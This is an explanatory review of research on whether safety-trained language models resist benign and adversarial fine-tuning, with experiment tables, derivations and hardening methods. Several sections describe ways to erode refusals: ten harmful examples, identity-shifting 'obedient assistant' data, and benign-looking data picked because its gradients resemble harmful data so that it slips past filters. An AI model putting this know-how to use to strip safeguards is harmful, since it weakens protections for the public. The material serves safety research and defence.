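# Whether the same model properties predict robustness to benign and to adversarial fine-tuning

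## The two kinds of fine-tuning and how robustness to them is measured

A large language model goes through several rounds of training before release. The first and longest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. A model that has only been pretrained has no particular tendency to decline requests, and continues a request for help with fraud much as it continues a recipe. Developers then train the model to follow instructions and to be safe. For safety, they show it harmful requests paired with the answers they want, or they collect people's judgments of which of two answers is better and reward the model for producing the preferred kind (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani et al., 2025) describes the intended result as a model that complies with ordinary prompts and refuses harmful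 ones. A refusal declines the request, often with a short apology or an offer of something harmless instead.

The developer releases this safety-trained model, the starting model, and other people fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals in two ways. In benign fine-tuning, someone trains the model on harmless data for an ordinary purpose, such as answering a hotel's booking questions better, and the model becomes less safe as a side effect. In adversarial fine-tuning, someone deliberately trains the model to comply with harmful requests. A model's robustness is how little its compliance with harmful requests rises after a stated kind and amount of fine-tuning. Each model therefore has at least two robustness figures, and a model that does well on one may not do well on the other.

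### What fine-tuning changes

A model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Write θ for the weights of the starting model. Each training example *i* consists of background instructions *s*, a user's message *u* and the answer *a* that the trainer wants. Fine-tuning looks for a change Δθ that makes the wanted answers as probable as possible:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

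This expression has no term for safety, so the procedure does not penalize a change in the weights that improves the answers about bookings but also weakens refusal.

Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is cheaper: it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that sit beside them. For a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, the tuned model computes (up to a scaling factor) with

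$$W' = W + BA,$$

where *B* has *d* rows and only *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. With *r* = 16 and a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, the trainer adjusts about 131,000 numbers in place of 16.8 million. The restriction does not protect refusals. Alssum and colleagues point to work from 2023 in which malicious training through LoRA eroded safety too.

*DataShield* (2026) compared a model's internal activity on harmful requests before and after benign fine-tuning. Harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separable in that activity, but the model's tendency to comply had increased. This suggests that the tuned model still detects harmful requests but refuses them less often.

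### Who has to care about both

Developers who publish a model's weights cannot recall the copies or control how people modify them. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) lists about 2,700 tagged derivatives of just four small open models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Most people who adapt a model want it to perform a particular task, but some want to remove its refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) counts thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Users can also switch off any filter that runs outside the model, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights and survive changes by both negligent and malicious users.

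Few developers test how their models respond to adversarial fine-tuning. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight release with reported tests of this kind before publication, OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that release testing should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify a model. OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned the larger model in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity, and concluded that the model did not reach its "High" capability level in either area. These tests measured how dangerous the model could become. Whether its refusals survive fine-tuning is a separate question, since *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss to refuse certain unsafe requests.

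Companies that sell fine-tuning keep the model's weights private but let customers supply the training data. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI warned in a January 2024 policy brief that this brings the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. Alssum and colleagues add that the seller is responsible for what the tuned model produces. To reduce these risks, Microsoft screens the training data and then evaluates the tuned model before a customer can deploy it. OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 safety categories and blocks it if too many answers fail, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide. Screening the data is not enough, because harmless examples that weaken safety usually pass the filters that catch openly harmful ones (*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, 2026). OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new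 jobs from existing customers from January 6, 2027.

### The 2023 experiments

Research on both effects usually starts from experiments that Qi, Zeng and colleagues published in October 2023 in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned both Meta's open Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo on three tiers of data. The first tier was openly harmful and paired requests for prohibited help with answers that gave it. The second, which they called identity-shifting, consisted of ten conversations with no toxic content in which the model takes on the persona of an absolutely obedient assistant. The third was benign and used public datasets of ordinary instructions, Alpaca and Dolly, plus a set of questions about images for Llama-2.

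To measure the damage, they wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5.

| Training data | Amount | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 10 examples, 5 passes | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
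| Openly harmful | 50 examples, 5 passes | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| Openly harmful | 100 examples, 5 passes | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Identity-shifting | 10 examples, 3 passes | 0% → 7.3% | 0% → 54.2% |
| Identity-shifting | 10 examples, 5 passes | 0% → 49.1% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Identity-shifting | 10 examples, 10 passes | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Benign (Alpaca) | 1 pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
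| Benign (Dolly) | 1 pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| Benign (LLaVA-Instruct, images) | 1 pass | not run | 0% → 18.8% |

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples damaged safety far more than fine-tuning on a whole benign dataset. It cost less than twenty cents on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five weight updates on Llama-2. The damage from benign fine-tuning was unintended, and it was greater for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories, in both models and on every benign dataset. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made this damage worse, but extra passes over the data did not reliably do so.

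GPT-3.5 Turbo lost more than Llama-2 on both openly harmful and benign data, but two models are too few to show that the two weaknesses are correlated. The models also trained under different conditions, since OpenAI's service fixed nearly all the settings for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their ranking can also depend on how long they are trained. In the identity-shifting rows, Llama-2 looks much weaker than GPT-3.5 Turbo after three passes, but the order is reversed after ten.

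Qi and colleagues also saw that the tiers can overlap. An attacker who knows that harmless data can weaken safety might search for the harmless dataset that weakens it most. Any filter would classify that data as benign, but the fine-tuning would still be adversarial because the attacker chose the data to weaken safety.

### The same effects in newer models

Later work has found both effects in models several generations newer. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) trained four models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families for one pass with LoRA on up to five kinds of harmless data, and averaged refusal rates over seven benchmarks. Refusal fell in 15 of 16 cases, by widely varying amounts. Training on mathematics lowered it by between 0 and 5.6 percentage points, while training on the broad instructions in Dolly lowered it by 26 to 44. Programming data lowered it by 0.3 points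 in Qwen3-4B and 64.5 in Llama-3.2-3B.

Even the small safety loss reported for mathematics training may not be reliable. Seth and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B lost only 2.8 points of safety after such training, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety loss in the same model after LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, though less than after harmful training. Different training settings or scoring probably explain the gap, which is a reason to treat any such figure as specific to both the model and the test.

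Fine-tuning on data from real businesses also reduces refusals. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* fine-tuned models on 5,000 pairs of messages from a booking service's customer support, and the share of strong refusals fell from 42.6% to single digits on average across models. When Seth and colleagues trained a clinical assistant on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors, its score on medical exam questions held steady, so a team checking only that score would have missed the 29.5-point fall in refusals on one standard benchmark.

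Casper and colleagues conclude that a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning have consistently been enough to undo even the best current safety training. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects in a set of open models that includes the Qwen3 family.

### Two quantities

To compare models' harmful compliance, researchers mostly use a second language model to rate their answers. This rating is called the harmfulness score. The obvious alternative is to search answers for phrases like "I can't help with that", but a fine-tuned model may refuse in a new style. The search therefore misses refusals, and it misses more of them in some models than in others, according to *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026). On StrongREJECT, a widely used version of the model-based rating, scores run from 0 for a refusal or a useless answer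 to 1 for full and convincing compliance. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) repeated the Dolly experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models, which ended with average scores of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.22.

Measured robustness also depends on the choice of harmful requests. One of Seth and colleagues' tuned models refused 79.5% of the requests in one benchmark but 22.1% of those in another.

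Fix a judge and a set of harmful requests, and let *H(M)* be the average harmfulness score of model *M*. Let *T* be a set of ordinary tasks, and let *M*<sub>*t*</sub> be the model after normal training on task *t*. Benign robustness concerns the average rise:

$$B(M) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \big[\, H(M_t) - H(M) \,\big]$$

A low *B* means a robust model, but the average depends on which tasks it includes. For example, if we measure lost refusals instead of added harmfulness, Seth and colleagues' Gemma-3-4B lost 0.0 points on mathematics, 22.9 on programming and 26.4 on Dolly, a mean of 16.4. Their Qwen3-4B lost 4.6, 0.3 and 31.1 on the same tasks, a mean of 12.0. Qwen3-4B has the lower mean even though it lost more on mathematics and Dolly, so a company that never trains on code should prefer Gemma-3-4B.

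An attacker has no interest in averages. Attackers can try several kinds of data and many settings, and keep whichever result serves them best. Let *a* stand for an attack and λ for its settings (learning rate, number of steps and so on), and let *U* be a measure of general ability. The adversarial quantity is a worst-case score:

$$A(M) = \max_{a,\,\lambda}\ H(M_{a,\lambda}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(M_{a,\lambda}) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\, U(M)$$

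Subtracting *H(M)* turns this into an increase, which makes little difference for a model that refused nearly everything to begin with. The condition on the right is the utility limit. Hossain and colleagues set ε at 0.10 and measure ability with MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, so a model that scored 50% before the attack must still score at least 45% afterward to count. Without this limit, the search can select a model that agrees to everything but may be too damaged to be much use to a criminal. When they let the search maximize harmfulness without the limit, one version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

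A published worst-case score is a lower bound on the true maximum, which nobody can compute. Hossain and colleagues, for example, try 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, and a better search could only raise the score.

The two quantities are related because an attacker can also train on harmless data. If the attacks include the ordinary tasks, and the models tuned on those tasks stay within the utility limit, then *A(M)* is at least as large as the harmfulness after any of them. A low worst-case score would therefore guarantee good behavior under benign fine-tuning. The converse does not hold, since a model can remain safe after fine-tuning on every ordinary task and still become harmful after fine-tuning on ten well-chosen examples.

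### Three meanings of "share predictors"

The claim that the two kinds of robustness share predictors can mean any of three things, and each calls for different evidence.

- **Correlation.** Across models, *B* and *A* rise and fall together. To check this, researchers run both tests on many models and compare the rankings.
- **Common forecast.** Some property of the starting model, measured before any fine-tuning, forecasts both *B* and *A*. Size is one candidate, and so is some feature of the model's internal activity. A good predictor of this kind would spare a developer much of the testing.
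- **Transfer.** Hardening, meaning extra training before release to make safety survive later fine-tuning, lowers *A* whenever it lowers *B*, or the reverse. This is a claim about cause and effect, so it needs a comparison of the same model with and without the hardening.

A property can predict both kinds of robustness even if models that do better on one do worse on the other. Suppose four models of 1, 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters have average rises in harmfulness of 0.30, 0.22, 0.15 and 0.08 after benign fine-tuning. Their worst-case scores after adversarial fine-tuning are 0.60, 0.68, 0.77 and 0.86, perhaps because a larger model writes fuller answers once it complies. Size perfectly predicts how the models rank on both measures, but in opposite directions, so a buyer who picks the model least affected by benign fine-tuning gets the one that is most harmful after an attack.

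If the worst-case scores are reversed, so that the smallest model has 0.86 and the largest 0.60, the benign and worst-case scores correlate perfectly across the four models, and size still predicts both. The developer of the 8-billion-parameter model then tries to harden it before release by mixing refusals into a large batch of mathematics and programming exercises. Its average benign rise drops from 0.15 to 0.05, but its worst-case score stays at 0.68 because the attacker's data looks nothing like those exercises. The improvement does not transfer, despite the correlation between the two scores.

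## The case that one weakness lies behind both

Benign and adversarial fine-tuning run the same procedure on the same weights. If safety training makes refusal depend on a small, easily disturbed part of a model, any further training could disturb it, and harmful data would just do so faster. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, trace failures under both kinds of fine-tuning to a single flaw in how models learn to refuse. Later researchers have described the weakness geometrically and looked for signs that harmless and harmful data change a model in similar ways.

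### Refusal rests on the first few words

A model writes an answer one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each choice depends on everything before it. The probability of a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is therefore a product:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x) \times p(h_2, h_3, \ldots \mid x, h_1)$$

Safety training can bring this product close to zero by lowering only the first factor. The model then almost never begins a harmful answer, but if it did, it would be about as likely to continue as it was before the training. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

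The researchers found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 experiments with "I cannot" or "I apologize". These openings account for much of the model's safety. The pretrained-only Llama-2-7B answered 68.6% of the same requests harmfully, but only 2.1% when the researchers made its answers begin "I apologize, but I cannot". It had no safety training, so it must have learned from ordinary text that help rarely follows such an apology. Conversely, when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. The two models' next-token probabilities on harmful answers differed most over the first few tokens.

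Part of the explanation is that people seldom write training answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals, so the model gets little practice at recovering. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. Once a refusal is under way, even a pretrained-only model gives the rest of it a high probability, so the later tokens produce only a small gradient, which is the direction and size of the weight change they call for. If the model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at those positions is smaller than *C*√(2ε) when safety training begins, where *C* is an upper limit on how strongly the weights affect the model's raw outputs. The training signal therefore concentrates on the opening of the refusal.

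Near-certainty is a simplification. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the token probabilities in a refusal rise sharply after the first few positions but level off around one half, because a refusal can continue in many equally good ways. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also reports strong gradients at early positions and weak ones later.

Both kinds of fine-tuning change these opening tokens most. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the gradients were largest at the first few tokens. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates and to 87.9% after six.

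On benign data, the largest gradients fell in the same place because Llama-2-7B-Chat is very likely to open a helpful answer with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the answers in datasets of summaries or database queries have no such opening. Training away the friendly opening takes large updates, and Qi and colleagues suggest that these also disturb the openings of refusals. Most of the increase in harmful answers came early, which is consistent with this explanation. Ten updates on dialogue summaries raised the rate of harmful answers to 22.1%, and more than 600 updates raised it only to 25.5%. For database queries, the figures were 13.6% and 14.9%.

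Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that a fixed refusal opening, without any change to the weights, cut harmful answers by 50% in models that benign fine-tuning had made unsafe. Much of what the models need in order to refuse evidently survives the fine-tuning.

### Holding the opening in place

If the opening tokens are the common weakness, keeping them stable should protect a model from both kinds of data. Qi and colleagues tested this by changing the objective of fine-tuning. Let *y*<sub>*t*</sub> be the *t*-th token of the answer that the trainer wants, *p*<sub>0</sub> the starting model and *p* the model during training. The new objective, averaged over the training examples, is

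$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{t} -\frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta_t \log r_t\big), \qquad r_t = \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). The ratio *r*<sub>*t*</sub> starts at 1 and rises as training makes the wanted token more likely. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the objective multiplies the gradient at each token by

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

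This multiplier is 1 at the start and shrinks as *r*<sub>*t*</sub> grows, faster for larger β. When a token has become three times as likely, β = 2 cuts the multiplier to 0.2, while β = 0.1 leaves it at about 0.95. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, which makes the opening harder to change but leaves the rest of the answer almost free to adapt.

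The table gives the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning. Before it, neither model exceeded 2%.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B-Chat, ordinary → constrained | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, ordinary → constrained |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% → 4.6% | 81.6% → 1.9% |
| 100 identity-shifting examples | 79.5% → 8.1% | 83.6% → 9.1% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% → 3.2% | 2.0% → 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% → 3.2% | 2.8% → 2.4% |
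| School mathematics | 3.3% → 2.0% | 2.9% → 1.7% |

The constrained models still learned their tasks. Llama-2 lost the most on mathematics, where its accuracy was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary training. Setting β to 2 for every token also kept the model safe but reduced its mathematics accuracy to 2.1%.

These results are less convincing evidence of a common weakness than they seem, because the constrained runs, unlike the ordinary ones, also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates. In a control experiment, the gradual start alone cut Llama-2's harmful answers from 23.4% to 3.8% after training on summaries and from 15.4% to 3.3% after training on database queries. It did not help after training on the 100 harmful examples, when 89.4% of answers were still harmful. With the constraint but no gradual start, only 2.0% of answers were harmful after database queries,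 but 23.1% were after summaries and 29.1% after harmful examples.

A defender of the shared-weakness view can answer that a gradual start shrinks exactly the early updates that affect the opening tokens, but that harmful data produces updates too strong for this to be enough. This reading is reasonable, but the same numbers also fit two separate problems, one of them easy to fix.

Gemma also fits this view poorly. Benign training barely affected it, yet harmful training damaged it almost as badly as it damaged Llama-2. But Qi and colleagues trained Gemma at a quarter of the learning rate they used for Llama-2, so the benign training may have been too weak a test.

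A company that sells fine-tuning can impose the constraint, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out. Qi and colleagues therefore also tried changing the starting model. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests, in many cases showing it how to return to a refusal after an answer had begun harmfully. This improved both kinds of robustness, but by very different amounts. After ordinary fine-tuning on summaries, the new model gave harmful answers to 2.1% of requests, compared with 23.4% for the original. After ordinary fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, it did so for 55.2%, compared with 88.9%.

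### How harmless training reaches safety-sensitive weights

Safety seems to depend on a small number of directions in the space of a model's billions of weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers an account of why training on mathematics affects those directions, when it would be expected to miss them almost entirely.

They begin with a set of requests *x* and the answers *y* that a safe model should give. The Fisher information matrix records how sensitive the probabilities of those answers are to each change in the weights:

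$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log p(y \mid x)\ \nabla \log p(y \mid x)^{\top}\big]$$

For a small weight change Δθ, the average fall in the log-probability of the safe answers is approximately

$$L(\Delta\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

Each eigenvector of *F* is a direction in which the weights can move, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly moving that way reduces safety. Moving 0.1 along a direction with eigenvalue 100 reduces safety by 0.5, while the same move along one with eigenvalue 0.01 reduces it by 0.00005. The safety-sensitive subspace consists of the *d* directions with the largest eigenvalues. If fine-tuning moved a model's *n* weights at random, only about *d*/*n* of the squared length of the move would fall inside the subspace. With *d* = 100 and *n* = 8 billion, that is one part in 80 million.

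Real training is not random, and its direction changes along the way. Let *g* be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting model and *H* the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. After a short training time *t*, the weights have moved by

$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,H g + O(t^3)$$

The gradient *g* may lie almost entirely outside the safety-sensitive subspace, in which case the first term does no harm. But *Hg* can still point into the subspace, and the second term then bends the path toward it.

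A model with only two weights shows the effect. Let *a* be the weight that matters for the new task and *b* the weight that matters for refusal, both starting at 0. Suppose the fine-tuning loss near the start is −*a* − *kab*, and the safety loss is ½λ*b*².

1. At the start, changing *b* makes no difference to the fine-tuning loss, so training moves only *a*, which grows roughly as *t*.
2. Once *a* is above zero, a higher *b* also reduces the fine-tuning loss, and training pushes *b* up at a speed of about *kt*.
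3. By time *t*, *b* has reached about *kt*²/2.
4. The safety loss depends on the square of *b*, so it is about λ*k*²*t*⁴/8.

Springer and colleagues derive the same pattern for large models under three conditions, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition. The safety loss must be concentrated in a few directions, each with an eigenvalue of at least λ. The initial gradient must lie almost entirely outside those directions, and curvature must push the weights into them with a strength of at least γ. Early in training, the safety loss then grows at least in proportion to λγ²*t*⁴, where *t* is training time, so doubling *t* multiplies this minimum by 16. This would explain why a model can seem stable for a while and then quickly stop refusing harmful requests.

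The derivation assumes that the starting model matches the ideal safe answers exactly, that the loss is smooth, and that training follows the gradient continuously instead of in discrete steps on small batches. It covers only a short initial period of training. The bound on safety loss also has an error term that can grow as *t*³, which is larger than *t*⁴ for very small *t*, so the law holds only if that term is negligible. The safety loss is also a loss of log-probability, which need not translate proportionally into harmful answers.

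Harmful data's gradient points into the safety-sensitive subspace from the first step, so the distance moved there grows with *t* and the safety loss with *t*². In the two-weight model, a harmful dataset might have the loss −*a* − *cb*, which immediately moves *b*, the same weight through which benign data damages safety. With λ = 100 and *k* = *c* = 1, the safety loss at time 0.1 is 0.5 for the harmful data and 0.00125 for the benign data. At time 0.2 the losses are 2 and 0.02, so the ratio between them has fallen from 400 to 100.

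Experiments support parts of this account. Springer and colleagues estimated *F* from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominate it. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern, with the top direction carrying 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions.

Springer and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and calculated how much each weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, fully fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B scored between 1.38 and 1.77 after training on three ordinary datasets and 4.51 after training on openly harmful data. It scored 3.65 after training on bad medical advice and 3.82 after risky financial advice, and the weight changes from these two datasets overlapped with the sensitive directions in a similar way to those from the harmful data.

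One other dataset, 100 Alpaca examples chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful data, did similar damage (3.70), but its overlap did not clearly differ from that of ordinary data. This exception is important because the Alpaca examples have no overtly harmful content, whereas bad medical advice is harmful. The overlap also did not track harmfulness when the researchers used LoRA. No experiment tested the fourth-power law itself, because estimating γ required too much computation.

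### Harmless data that acts like harmful data

If both kinds of fine-tuning damage the same part of a model, the benign examples that do the most damage should change the weights much as harmful ones do. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by He, Xia and Henderson that suggests they do. Fine-tuning on 100 benign examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful data raised the rate of harmful answers to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 benign examples picked at random.

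*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* tracks how a model's weights change during training. It defines a danger direction as the weight change from fine-tuning on 3,000 harmful examples, and a safety direction as the change from training on 10,000 human preference judgments. During training on 5,000 Dolly examples, Qwen3-8B moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. Its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the first and fastest part of this drift, then dropped below 1 even though the drift had slowed. The score also depended on the amount of data. It was 3.8 after 3,000 Alpaca examples and −0.3 after 50,000. The drift toward danger appeared in all three models and on both datasets.

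Some of this shared movement may have little to do with harm. The danger direction and the benign fine-tuning both involve training on written answers, whereas the safety direction comes from training on comparisons between answers. Two rounds of training on written answers could move the weights in similar ways whatever the answers contain.

A better test is whether resemblance predicts damage. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* ranks each benign example by how far a single training step on it would move the model toward danger and away from safety, then fine-tunes on groups of 1,000 examples from across the ranking. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the rates of harmful answers after fine-tuning were 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%, from the highest-ranked group to the lowest. The rate fell from each group to the next in 10 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction. Rankings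 computed on Llama-3.1-8B also worked for Qwen3-8B, and vice versa, so the risk is partly a property of the data.

However, the results depend heavily on how resemblance is measured. In the same test, the group that the 2024 experiment's gradient method rated riskiest produced 3.5% harmful answers, while its middle group produced 38.7%. Guo and colleagues also found that collapse can occur without gradients that conflict with safety.

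Reddy and colleagues studied models that had become broadly harmful after training to write insecure code. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with those of the models' own harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one's gradient was more similar to those of the harmful answers 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model and 86.5% in a Mistral model, compared with 50% by chance.

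They then removed from Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 training examples, the 20% whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers. A standard prompt-based attack succeeded 37% of the time against Qwen3-1.7B trained on the remainder, down from 47.7% with the full collection. When a language model chose which 20% to remove by reading the text, the attack succeeded 47.3% of the time. Gradients therefore helped identify risky examples that the language model missed, though most of Qwen3-1.7B's vulnerability remained. The attack used only prompts, with no further fine-tuning.

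*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the resemblance arises because both kinds of data can train a model to answer where it would have refused. This fits the increased compliance that *DataShield* found after benign fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues assembled 1,000 harmless requests that safety-trained models were unusually likely to refuse, and paired them with harmless answers. A content filter flagged none of these examples. The table shows the average harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, of the fine-tuned models' responses to harmful requests outside the training data.

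| Model | Ordinary benign data | Harmless requests the model tended to refuse | Openly harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

The change spread to harmful requests only when the model initially refused a large share of the training requests and had no superficial cue that let it fit the data without becoming less inclined to refuse in general. In one comparison, Llama-3.1-8B initially refused 94% of the requests in one dataset and 91% in another, but only the first dataset offered such a cue. The model answered 5% of harmful requests without a refusal after training on the first dataset and 69% after training on the second.

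The effect was also larger when the model had more refusal to unlearn. Wang and colleagues built four datasets that paired the same harmless answers with different requests, which Llama-3.1-8B initially refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the time. After training, its harmfulness scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. In a mixture of 1,000 examples, increasing the share of these requests from 10% to 100% raised Llama-3.2-3B's score from 1.33 to 2.47, and most of the rise occurred above a share of 70%.

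The weight changes themselves only slightly resembled those from harmful training. Cosine similarity measures how close two changes are in direction, from 1 for identical directions to 0 for unrelated ones. Training on the specially built data produced changes with a similarity of 0.14 to those from one harmful dataset and 0.30 to those from another, compared with 0.11 and 0.29 for ordinary versions of the same requests. When Wang and colleagues considered only the 5% of values where the special and ordinary data differed most, the gap for the first harmful dataset widened to 0.13 against 0.04.

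They also tried to show that the switch from refusing to answering was the cause, by training on the same requests with refusals as the answers. Harmful answers disappeared, but one version of the model then refused every ordinary request and another refused two thirds of them. A model that refuses almost everything would give few harmful answers whatever the cause, so the control doesn't show whether the switch was responsible.

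*Safety Offset Learning* makes the link between harmless and harmful data more plausible but explains less about everyday fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues chose these requests to weaken refusals, so the training counts as adversarial. A company's booking questions rarely prompt a refusal, and ordinary benign data did almost no damage in these experiments.

### What the view predicts

In its simplest form, the view gives each model *M* a single sensitivity *s*<sub>*M*</sub> and each fine-tuning run *D* a dose δ<sub>*D*</sub>, which depends on the data and the amount of training. The rise in harmful compliance is then

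$$\Delta H(M, D) = f(s_M\, \delta_D)$$

where *f* increases with the dose and eventually levels off. Benign data usually delivers a small dose and harmful data a large one, but a model with low sensitivity should do comparatively well on both. Any property of the starting model that forecasts *s*<sub>*M*</sub> should forecast both kinds of robustness, and hardening that lowers *s*<sub>*M*</sub> should help against both.

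A large dose can hide the correlation. If *f*(*z*) = 1 − e<sup>−*z*</sup> and two models have sensitivities of 1 and 2, a benign dose of 0.1 raises harmful compliance by 0.10 in the first and 0.18 in the second. An adversarial dose of 3 raises it by 0.95 and 1.00, a difference that a noisy test could easily miss. If strong attacks fail to separate models that benign fine-tuning separates, a defender of the view can therefore attribute the failure to harmful compliance being near its maximum in both models, and only weaker attacks can show whether the view is right.

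A clear reversal would be much harder to reconcile with a single weakness. One model might keep its refusals better than another through long benign training but lose more of them to a few harmful examples. If both results were well below the ceiling, no single sensitivity could explain them both.

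## The case that they are separate properties

Those who see two separate properties argue that an ordinary company has no preference about which weights change, while an attacker keeps whatever data and settings do the most damage. Benign fine-tuning therefore tests how a model responds to a typical change in its weights, and adversarial fine-tuning tests how it responds to something close to the worst change. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other, in which case a single sensitivity score would not describe its robustness to both.

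### An average and a maximum

An illustration with invented numbers shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a model's weights can move in 1,000 independent directions, and a step *u* of length 1 causes harm

$$h(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{1000} \lambda_i u_i^2, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{1000} u_i^2 = 1$$

Here *u*<sub>*i*</sub> is the part of the step in direction *i*, and λ<sub>*i*</sub> is the sensitivity of safety to that direction. The expression is the quadratic safety loss ½Δθ<sup>⊤</sup>*F*Δθ, written along the eigenvectors of *F*. In a random step, each *u*<sub>*i*</sub>² averages 1/1,000, so the average harm is half the mean of the λ values. The worst step goes entirely in the most sensitive direction, so its harm is half the largest λ.

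| Model | Values of λ | Average harm | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 1,000 are 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | One is 500.5, the other 999 are 0.5 | 0.5 | About 250 |
| B after hardening | One is 500.5, the other 999 are 0.05 | About 0.28 | About 250 |
| C | All 1,000 are 2 | 1 | 1 |

A and B suffer the same average harm, but the worst step does 500 times as much damage in B as in A. Testing more random steps would hardly reveal this, because about 95% of them cause harm below 1.2 in B. Hardening that shrinks B's 999 small values nearly halves the average harm but leaves the worst case unchanged. The ranking can also reverse, since C is twice as fragile as B on average but 250 times as robust against the worst step.

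A low average harm only very loosely limits the worst case. The largest λ cannot exceed the sum of all the λs, so the worst harm is at most 1,000 times the average here, and at most 8 billion times the average in a model with 8 billion weights.

### Random and worst steps in real models

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) tested four open models by moving their weights in random directions. Each model stayed about as safe as before within a region around its starting weights, which the paper calls a safety basin. Larger models had wider basins.

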